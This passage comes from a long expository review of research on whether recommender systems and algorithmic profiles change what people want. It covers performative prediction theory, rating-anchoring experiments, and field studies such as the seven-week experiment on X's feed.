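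The experiment shows that likes and dislikes can mislead anyone fitting a preference model. Random assignment made the groups' tastes equal on average, yet an engineer who took likes and dislikes at face value would conclude that one group had opinions about nearly twice as many songs as the other. Cen and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a new algorithm and finds that users click "like" more often. The users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may enjoy them less and be trying harder to correct them.

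### Looking at one's own profile

In two small studies, people saw detailed profiles based on their own data. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tested a program called ASPECT on 20 employees of one organisation. ASPECT uses an OpenAI model to read 90 days of a person's meeting transcripts and chats and rate the person on 92 statements from a questionnaire about communication style, such as "I like to talk a lot." The employees rated themselves on the same statements and then compared the two sets of scores, with excerpts from their own conversations as evidence.

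Across 411 reviews of individual traits, employees agreed with ASPECT in 141 and reached no clear decision in 55. In the other 215, they disagreed at first, then kept their own rating in 142 cases, moved part of the way towards ASPECT's score in 42 and adopted it in 31. People who disagreed with the program revised their view of themselves about a third of the time, though the researchers warn that the counts are approximate.

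It is less clear whether these people learned something true. One employee concluded that they had underestimated how much they talked, which the transcripts could confirm. Others decided that they were more structured than they had thought, and one wondered whether they had been too harsh on themselves. But ASPECT rated employees 1.39 points higher for structure than they rated themselves, on a five-point scale, and employees with higher ASPECT scores did not tend to rate themselves higher. The employees who changed their minds may have discovered a real strength or accepted a flattering score that ASPECT gives almost everyone.

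For *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues interviewed 14 people as each explored a map of everything they had watched on YouTube, typically 20,000 to 40,000 videos. YouTube's own inferences are secret, so the researchers used a language model to simulate what an algorithm might infer. Nine participants thought these simulated inferences were accurate, and twelve said the map helped them consider whether their viewing matched their interests and goals. One was shocked at how much time they had spent on videos they did not really want to watch. They compared it to eating junk food without a mirror, and thought they might now cut down.

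That person accepted the description and wanted to stop fitting it, the opposite of what happened with the watch. However, all 14 participants had degrees, and the researchers relied on one-hour interviews and did not measure how people described themselves before and after. The study also could not answer another participant's question: "Has this mirror changed because I changed it", or because the algorithm had changed?

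### Influence without a label

People's self-descriptions can also change when nobody has classified them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate themselves from 0 to 100% on 20 traits before and after a conversation with the chatbot GPT-4o. Half the participants discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

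After the personal conversations, people's self-ratings were closer to the chatbot's. The average difference fell from about 21 percentage points per trait to about 19. It did not change significantly after the impersonal conversations. Across all 92 people, the effect was medium-sized by the usual convention (d = 0.51), but a shift of two points on a 100-point slider is small, and Li and colleagues describe it as short-term. Of the 46 people who had personal conversations, 33 noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

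The chatbot did not need to describe anyone to produce this effect, since the measured traits came up explicitly in only 13 of 1,919 conversational turns. The researchers attribute the shift to social influence, because people's views of themselves also converge when they talk to one another. Mood could be another explanation. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive, so if GPT-4o rated itself highly on those, anyone who felt better about themselves after a pleasant conversation would have moved towards its ratings. The people who moved furthest enjoyed the conversation most, which fits both explanations.

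This influence differs from a looping effect because it does not depend on how the system categorises the person. Everyone used the same chatbot with the same default personality, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly more alike. The hot chocolate ads, by contrast, affected people differently depending on whether the label suited them. A chatbot that also builds profiles of its users could have both effects at once. If its users came to resemble their profiles, researchers would have to check how much of the change came from the profiles and how much from talking to the chatbot.

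### Did anyone's wants change?

Most of these experiments did not test whether people would choose differently from the same options when they weren't thinking about the algorithm. People changed their behaviour in the AI assessment studies and the music experiment, but the designs of those studies give good reason to think that their underlying habits and tastes stayed the same. ASPECT and the GPT-4o conversations changed how people described themselves. Algorithmic Mirror prompted at least one person to consider watching less, but perhaps only by reminding them of what they already wanted.

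The advertising studies come closest to showing that people change. Students who believed that the restaurant ad reflected their browsing were keener on the coupon than students who saw the same offer without that belief. But their tastes may not have changed. They may have treated the ad as a recommendation from someone who knew their habits, and concluded that they would enjoy the food. This would also explain why targeting by age and gender did not have the same effect.

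The charity result is harder to explain this way, because a speaker ad gives people no information about whether a charity deserves their money. People who saw the ad may have come to care more about the environment, or they may have wanted to act like the green consumer the ad implied they were. Either would be a change in what they wanted. But the evidence is that people said they were interested in donating after seeing a single ad, and Summers and colleagues found such effects only when the label was already at least moderately accurate.

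## When does a prediction about people make itself true?

The advertising and hiring experiments each tested one step of a loop. A recommender repeats the loop many times, and the outcome is hard to predict from a single step. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 2020 as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). The mathematics shows when retraining settles on predictions that come true, and why such predictions may reveal little about the people.

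### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of an economy were impossible, because people would act on a forecast and so change the result. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can win votes for the leader (the bandwagon effect) or for the trailing candidate (the underdog effect).

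Their argument can be shown on a simple graph. Suppose a forecaster announces that a candidate will get a share s of the vote, and the candidate gets R(s). The forecast is correct if R(s) = s. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and results up the side, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve R meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For example, if R(s) = 0.3 + 0.5s, announcing 50% produces 55% and announcing 70% produces 65%, but announcing 60% produces 60%.

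The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. It also concerns one number for a whole population, whereas a preference model predicts separately for each person.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field. They write θ for all the numbers that training adjusts, such as the vectors on a video site. D(θ) is the distribution of people's records and choices that results from using the model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

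Engineers also need a measure of error, called a loss. With squared error, if a model gives someone a 0.3 probability of picking a genre, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if they pick it and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if they don't. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would have a lower average loss. Retraining on those data therefore leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce.

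A company can therefore check for stability by retraining on new data and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check for optimality, it would have to know how people would respond to every other model it might have used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to doubt the model even when a better one exists.

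### When retraining settles down

Suppose a viewer picks a certain genre with probability p = 0.1 + 0.6θ, where θ is now a single number, the model's prediction of that probability. The viewer picks the genre more often when the prediction is higher, perhaps because the site gives the genre more room on the page. With squared error, the best prediction is p itself, so each retraining replaces θ with the rate that the old θ produced.

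Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196. Starting from θ = 1, it gives 0.7, then 0.52, then 0.412. Both sequences approach 0.25, the only prediction that comes true, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance, so after ten rounds even the sequence that began at 1 is within 0.005 of 0.25.

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues states when this happens in general. It uses three quantities:

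- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The researchers measure the distance between two sets of data as the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if shovelling a heap of earth into a new shape. In the example, ε is 0.6.
- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.
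- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1 and each round multiplies the distance by 0.6, as in the example. The theorem holds because a small change in the model shifts the data only a little, and the loss rises steeply enough around its minimum that this shift can't move the next model very far.

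Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions fails. If the loss is a sloping line instead of a bowl, the model can jump between −1 and 1 forever, even if people hardly respond to it. However, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large class of algorithms converges to stability no matter how people respond. These algorithms learn from data as they arrive, and in the long run their average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Learning systems therefore commonly end up stable.

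### The most accurate model may be wrong about people

The stable prediction of 0.25 is correct, but it isn't the one with the lowest error. The average squared error in the example is

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the viewer is, and the second how wrong the prediction is. At θ = 0.25 the second part is zero, so the total error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. At θ = 0 the viewer still picks the genre 10% of the time, so the prediction is slightly wrong, but the total error is only 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Predicting zero nearly halves the error because it makes the viewer more predictable. Zero is the performatively optimal prediction, since the error keeps rising as θ goes from 0 to 1.

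An engineer could not learn this from the stable model's data. Those data come from people who pick the genre a quarter of the time, so predicting zero would give an error of 0.25 on them, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, or fitting people as they currently behave, and steering, or moving them to where prediction is easier. Switching the prediction from 0.25 to 0 raises the error by 0.0625 through learning and lowers it by 0.15 through steering, which raises the question of whether a system could have an incentive to make its users predictable.

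Steering can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be adapted to viewers. Suppose that if a site predicted 50% for everyone, one group would pick a genre 70% of the time and another 30%. For every ten points that a group's prediction moves away from 50%, its behaviour moves two points in the same direction. The stable predictions are then 75% and 25%, which match the groups' behaviour. The optimal predictions, which have the lowest error, are about 83% and 17%, although the groups then pick the genre 77% and 23% of the time. The optimal predictions reduce the error only slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.183, but they overstate the difference between the groups.

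The theory limits the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. For the single viewer, this guarantees only that the two predictions are within 0.6 of each other, which is not very informative when both must lie between 0 and 1.

### Two identical viewers

Now suppose the site shows the genre only if θ is at least 0.5. Every viewer picks it with probability 0.9 if the site shows it and 0.1 if not. Two viewers are identical, but the site's first guess is 0.45 for one and 0.55 for the other, perhaps because one once clicked on something by accident.

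The site hides the genre from the first viewer, who picks it 10% of the time, and shows it to the second, who picks it 90% of the time. Retraining changes the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9, where they stay. Each prediction exactly matches how often that viewer picks the genre, and the squared error is only 0.09. Both predictions are also performatively optimal, so distinguishing stable models from optimal ones does not reveal the problem here.

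The cutoff prevents the convergence theorem from applying. Moving θ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises p by 0.8, and a smaller step across the cutoff would raise it by as much, so no value of ε is large enough. Cutoffs like this are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. A recommender has a cutoff between the items that fit on the screen and those ranked below them.

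More data would not correct the mistake. If the site re-estimated the first viewer's rate from 20 visits, it would show the genre only if the viewer had picked it at least ten times. Someone who picks it 10% of the time has about a seven in a million chance of doing that.

With a thousand such viewers, half starting at each guess, the site would appear to have found two types of people. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates people, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who took the predicted action than to a random person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The site's first guesses would also score 0.5 if everyone saw the same page, because the viewers are identical. After one round of treatment and retraining, the AUC is 0.90.

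Accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show that the site has discovered a category. "Fan of the genre" is a self-fulfilling category here, since it fits these viewers only because the site treated them as fans. An engineer could check this by hiding the genre from some of the supposed fans. Their rate would drop to 10%, whereas people with a settled taste might go looking for the genre. Nobody's wants have to change for this to happen. The same problem can arise when developers retrain a reward model on ratings from people who use the chatbot it helped train.

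### Accuracy and harm

Stricter tests of accuracy, such as calibration, would not reliably expose such categories. In a calibrated model, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% chance of doing something go on to do it. Multicalibration requires this within many overlapping groups as well. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find multicalibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond to them, provided that it may choose at random between several predictions. A model can therefore pass this test whatever people are like, so passing is weak evidence about them.

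Such predictions can be the least accurate ones possible. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is 0.01 higher than the prediction if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower if the prediction is above 0.5. A model that alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can be calibrated to any desired precision. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 gives an error of 0.01. Perdomo calls the calibrated predictions undesirable because they are so uninformative. However, the accurate predictions make nearly everyone do the same thing, and the error does not measure whether that is good for them.

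*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from patients who would have benefited.

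Suppose, for illustration, that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours lived for six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast tumours live that long. If the two groups are the same size and the hospital stops treating patients with fast tumours, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. The model is now better at separating patients who live for six months from those who don't, because its use has shortened some patients' lives.

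A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. If the hospital then retrained the model, it would correctly predict 20%, which would seem to justify withholding the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to anyone's outcome. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

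The work uses theory and simulations but no patient data, so it shows that harmful self-fulfilling models can occur but not how common they are. Such models appeared in the simulations even when treatment effects were not extreme. The researchers recommend testing a model by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

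The hospital in the radiotherapy example wanted its patients to do well, but the designer in Penn (2025), *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, cares only about accuracy. People decide whether to comply with some standard, which is harder for some than for others. The algorithm receives a noisy signal of what each person did and rewards those it classifies as having complied. Among rules that reward high signals, which are evidence of compliance, the most accurate leads 81% of people to comply and classifies 78.7% correctly. If the algorithm instead rewards very low signals, complying reduces a person's chance of a reward. Only 13% then comply, and accuracy rises to 80.1% because people are easier to classify when nearly all of them behave the same way.

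A designer who chose the more accurate rule would gain 1.4 points of accuracy and lose 68 points of compliance. Penn assumes that the designer knows in advance how people will respond. Ordinary retraining would not arrive at this rule. Even in the data the rule produces, a high signal is better evidence of compliance than a low one, so an engineer who retrained on those data would reverse the rule. The danger comes from systems that can anticipate people's reactions and optimise for accuracy anyway.

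### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can make itself true or false, depending on how people respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts death, and doctors may respond to a bad prediction by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. The other predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and staff respond with follow-up care that keeps them out. The second model looks less accurate because the care worked, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might stop using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating".

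A self-defeating prediction may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is always 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and always 1 if it is lower. Retraining produces predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no prediction is stable. The best prediction is exactly 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

A viewer who is easily bored could produce a similar cycle. The site predicts a 0.9 chance that the viewer will pick cookery and fills the page with it. The viewer gets sick of cookery and picks it 10% of the time, so the site stops showing it, and the viewer starts to miss it. This is incongruent feedback in Vesterinen's sense, because the viewer keeps moving away from the category.

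Retraining still converges when resistance is milder. If p = 0.7 − 0.6θ, retraining from zero gives 0.7, 0.28, 0.53 and 0.38, which alternate above and below 0.4375 and get closer to it each time. The convergence theorem depends only on how strongly people respond to predictions, not on whether they move towards or away from them.

Whether engineers notice the feedback, however, depends greatly on its direction. In the bored viewer's case, the site predicts 0.9 but the observed rate is 0.1, giving a squared error of 0.73, which someone would probably investigate. For the two identical viewers, the error is 0.09 and nobody complains. A company that looks for feedback by watching for drops in accuracy will therefore tend to find the cases where people resist its categories and miss those where they come to fit them.

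### How far can a platform move people?

A forecast has no effect unless someone acts on it, so the size of these effects depends partly on who makes the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any single action available to it.

In the example with the cutoff, half the viewers pick the genre 90% of the time and half pick it 10% of the time. If the site can only show the genre to everybody or hide it from everybody, it can change the behaviour of half the viewers by 80 points, an average of 40 across all viewers. If it can decide separately for each viewer, it can reverse everyone's treatment and move all of them by 80 points, so personalisation doubles its power. This agrees with a more general result Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report from a simple economic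 model. In the same model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave.

A firm with no performative power can learn but not steer, and a firm's power limits how much it can gain from steering. Researchers can estimate a minimum for that power from a single experiment, because the firm's largest possible effect must be at least as big as the effect of any one action. In one set of experiments on online search, consistently moving the top result down the page cut its traffic by up to 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine this figure with assumptions about how much of a website's traffic comes from Google and how often the site ranks near the top. They conclude that Google could influence about 30% of visits to a competitor. That is a large effect on where people click, but the calculation does not measure whether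 they wanted to go somewhere else.

### Separating the prediction's effect from the person's taste

Companies rarely run such experiments for outsiders, so it would help to be able to measure the effect of predictions using ordinary records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) examine when this is possible. A model usually computes its prediction mechanically from a person's record, so researchers can't compare people who have the same record but got different predictions. If viewers with a score of 0.9 for a genre pick it 90% of the time, they may love it, or the site may have put it in front of them, and the data fit both explanations equally well. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data can show which explanation is right.

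The site can solve this problem by adding some random noise to its predictions. Similar viewers then get different pages, and the difference in their choices shows the effect of the predictions. Companies may be reluctant to do this because it could make the service worse, and a bank could hardly assign interest rates at random to see who defaults.

Cutoffs can take the place of randomness. Viewers with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have nearly the same history but see different pages, so a jump in their behaviour at 0.5 is probably due to the page. This jump makes the effect measurable, though it also stops the convergence theorem from applying. The comparison covers only viewers near the cutoff. To extend it to someone with a score of 0.9, an engineer must assume that a person's record and the prediction influence choices separately and that the two influences add up.

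A third method relies on the model's predictions following a more complicated pattern than people's own tastes. Suppose people's interest in a genre rises in a straight line with their age, but the site's predictions follow a curve. If their choices also follow a curve, the bend must come from the predictions. This works only if people's own tastes do follow a straight line, which is hard to check when nobody has seen those tastes without the site's influence.

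All these methods require the company to have recorded its predictions along with people's choices. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the methods on census data with simulated responses, and the methods worked when their assumptions held. Even then, they measure how predictions affect what people do, not what people want.

### What the mathematics leaves out of Hacking's loop

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that Hacking's looping effect arises in machine learning but that their formalism does not adequately capture it. One reason is that the formalism has no term for how people understand themselves. D(θ) links a model directly to the data it produces, without specifying the process in between. One viewer might watch more cookery because the page is full of it, and another because they found "cookery" on a list of their inferred interests and decided to live up to it. If they watch the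 same amount, the formalism does not distinguish between them. It also cannot describe what happens if the site publishes that list for the first time without changing the model. People's behaviour might change even though θ stayed the same, but in the basic framework D depends only on θ.

The framework also keeps its categories fixed while their parameters change. In the cutoff example, retraining raised a viewer's score from 0.55 to 0.9, but the definitions of the genre and of picking it stayed the same. In Hacking's cases, the categories themselves change. Psychiatrists changed their idea of what autism was, as well as their estimates of how many people were autistic. A recommender falls in between. Retraining can shift the vectors so that viewers fall into new unnamed types, which the mathematics can represent as a change in θ. But engineers decide in advance what the model predicts,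 such as whether someone finishes a video, and retraining does not change that.

Finally, the basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people have been through in the meantime. This rules out lasting changes in taste. A viewer who has spent five years with the genre on their page goes straight back to picking it 10% of the time once the site hides it. Some later versions of the theory, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, let the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. These versions could represent a viewer who, after those five years, picks the genre 30% of the time even when the site hides it.

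## Have recommender systems been shown to change what people want?

So far, this viewer exists only in mathematical models. To find a real example, researchers would have to record what people choose after the recommender is removed, and few have done so. Most experiments instead measure what the system showed people, what they did on the platform, or what ratings and opinions they gave when asked, all of which are easier to record.

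Behaviour on a platform is weak evidence of what people want, partly because users adapt what they do to influence what the system shows them. Ratings and stated opinions are better evidence, because people's answers aren't limited to the items on a page. The best evidence is what people choose without the system.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

The oldest evidence concerns star ratings. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, predicts how much each user will like a film. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) examined whether these predictions affect the ratings users then give. If they do, the ratings become less useful for predicting other people's tastes.

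In one experiment, users re-rated films while the site showed them some predictions that differed from their earlier ratings. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, people were generally consistent but tended to move towards the false prediction, and some switched between negative and positive ratings. In another experiment, people's ratings of films they had not rated before also leaned towards the prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it. Users were less satisfied with a system that gave them inaccurate predictions.

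Someone who rates an old film again has to remember how much they liked it, so the prediction may only have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by showing people something new and asking for a rating straight afterwards. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Most of them also saw the rating, out of five stars, that a recommender supposedly expected them to give. In fact, the researchers had made it up, and they decided at random whether each person saw 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The average ratings were:

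| When people saw the prediction | Predicted 4.5 | Predicted 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

A prediction shown after the episode affected ratings about as much as one shown before it, and the difference was well within chance. A prediction shown afterwards could not have changed the experience of watching, so it probably affected people as they chose a rating. When the researchers described the system as being in early development, the effect shrank so much that chance could explain it. This suggests that people treat a prediction as evidence of how much they liked the show, and give it less weight if they doubt the source.

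The second experiment used a working recommender. The researchers raised its predictions by 1.5 stars, lowered them by 1.5 or left them unaltered, and 197 people each watched a programme they had not seen before. People who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the system's unaltered prediction on average, and those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 below. Seeing the unaltered prediction made no difference compared with seeing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

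A pull of this size makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme three stars without seeing a prediction, and the site predicts four. The viewer gives 3.35, so the site records an error of 0.65 instead of 1. But the pull is too weak to sustain the error. If the site uses each rating as its prediction for the next programme of the same sort, the viewer gives the next one 3.12 and the one after that 3.04. The theory of performative prediction describes this kind of convergence, and the sensitivity here is 0.35. Anchoring alone would not produce a self-fulfilling category unless something else, such as a cutoff, stopped the correction.

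There are good reasons to doubt that these people's tastes had changed for long, if at all. They gave their ratings within minutes of seeing the prediction, and the size of the effect depends on how a site displays the prediction. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of a predicted rating bias people less than numerical ones, although no design removed the bias. They attribute part of the bias to scale compatibility, which means that a prediction has more influence when it uses the same scale as the answer. If people had come to like a show more, that liking would not depend on whether the site displayed the prediction as a bar or a number.

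Copying a number can't be the whole explanation, though. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* describes experiments in which recommendations also affected how much people would pay for an item, an amount they couldn't have copied from a star rating. Still, as with the restaurant coupon, people may have trusted the recommendation without their tastes changing.

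The results also raise the question of what a preference is. Adomavicius and colleagues describe the prediction as an anchor for a preference that people construct when asked for it. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the anchored rating as distorted and explores ways to remove the distortion before it enters the recommender's data. This assumes that people have an underlying preference separate from the rating they give. If people instead construct the preference when asked, the anchored rating may be as genuine as any other, but a preference constructed in a few seconds could be gone the next day. To find out, researchers would have to ask people again later without showing them a prediction.

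### Seven weeks on X's feed

Field experiments last longer and concern opinions that matter more to people than their opinion of a sitcom. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the study. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

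Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and the other switching it off for algorithmic-feed users.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 22% and 27% respectively. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%.

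Switching on the algorithm also changed people's behaviour on the platform. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7% against 8.0%), but the researchers could collect the lists of followed accounts for only 556 people in this group, so the difference amounts to about ten people.

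Opinions moved in the same direction:

- Issues that Republicans tend to stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5% of people's policy priorities in the group that switched, and 37.8% in the group that did not.
- 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6%.
- 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, against 33.4%.

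Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is small but probably real. It did not extend to which party people supported, or to affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

This is the best evidence here that a deployed recommender has changed what people think, but only some of it concerns what they want. A person can think worse of Zelensky because of something they read and still want the same outcome to the war. Policy priorities are closer to wants, since they reflect which problems people want the government to deal with first. But a feed could change even these by persuading someone that crime is rising, without making them care more about crime.

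It is also doubtful whether this was a looping effect, because the shift towards conservative posts did not depend on how the system had categorised people. The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%, as well as for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Other parts of the treatment did vary with the person, because the algorithm mainly promoted activists from the user's own side. The change in opinions also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare the two groups reliably. Such a difference would fit the hot chocolate experiment, where a label pushed people further in a direction they already leaned.

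### Why switching a feed off may change nothing

People who started on the algorithmic feed and moved to the chronological one did not become less conservative. If seven weeks without the algorithm had undone the effect of seven weeks with it, their index would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. It rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the experiment had 3,759 participants and the other had only 1,206, so a lack of data does not explain the result.

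The result matches an earlier one from Facebook and Instagram. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, Guess and colleagues worked with the platforms' owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The change greatly altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Because the experiment only switched an algorithm off, it does not show that the algorithm has no effect on opinions.

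Suppose, for example, that 20% of people on a chronological feed hold some opinion. After a few weeks on an algorithmic feed, another 5% adopt it, and they keep it because they now follow accounts that repeat it. An experiment that switches the algorithm on tests whether it can create the opinion, and will find a rise from 20% to 25%. An experiment that switches it off for long-standing users tests whether they need the algorithm to keep the opinion, and will find no change from 25%.

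Gauthier and colleagues found some evidence that X's algorithmic feed changed which accounts people chose to follow. After participants had spent seven weeks on that feed, the researchers looked at what they would have seen if they had switched back to the chronological one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60%. Since the algorithm doesn't order the chronological feed, the difference came from accounts that people had chosen to follow while using the algorithmic one. The finding comes from the minority of participants who ran the study's browser extension at the end, so the exact figure is uncertain.

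This is also the closest the experiment comes to measuring choices made without the system. Following an account takes one click, and its posts then keep appearing in the feed until the user unfollows it. Someone who followed an activist in the second week may have lost interest by the seventh without unfollowing them. Asking people to rebuild their lists from scratch would have given better evidence of what they wanted by then.

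No one in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the people who lost it were not the same people who gained it. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more of them had been to college, and they used X more often. The contrast between switching on and switching off remained after adjusting for such differences. But people who insist on a chronological feed may also want more control, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out an effect of such traits. Some of these people had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment did not necessarily capture their first exposure.

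Differences between platforms could also explain why only some experiments find effects. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the summer of 2023, but another company's algorithm, or X's in another year, might favour something else. Gauthier and colleagues also note that earlier studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search results found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with.

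Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Party loyalty barely changes in seven weeks whatever people read, so an experiment on X that measured only loyalty and polarisation would also have found no effect. But polarisation can change when researchers target specific kinds of post. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or anti-democratic attitudes, up or down within X's algorithmic feed, which affected how people felt about the other party. Switching on the whole algorithm changes many things at once, including showing people more posts from activists and more entertainment, and the effects of some of these changes may cancel out.

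Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the same explanation. Facebook users who deactivated their accounts in a 2018 experiment became less polarised. Leaving removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking, so any effects those accounts were sustaining can fade. It also removes everything else about Facebook, which makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to the recommender.

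### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

People may also behave differently after an experiment because the system has learned something about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10% of its users.

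The platform did this through its ranking, which normally scores each video based on the user, the video and the context, such as the time of day. For the chosen users, the platform added a constant to the score of every reminder, which made it more likely to rank among the ten to twenty videos that the app fetched next. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

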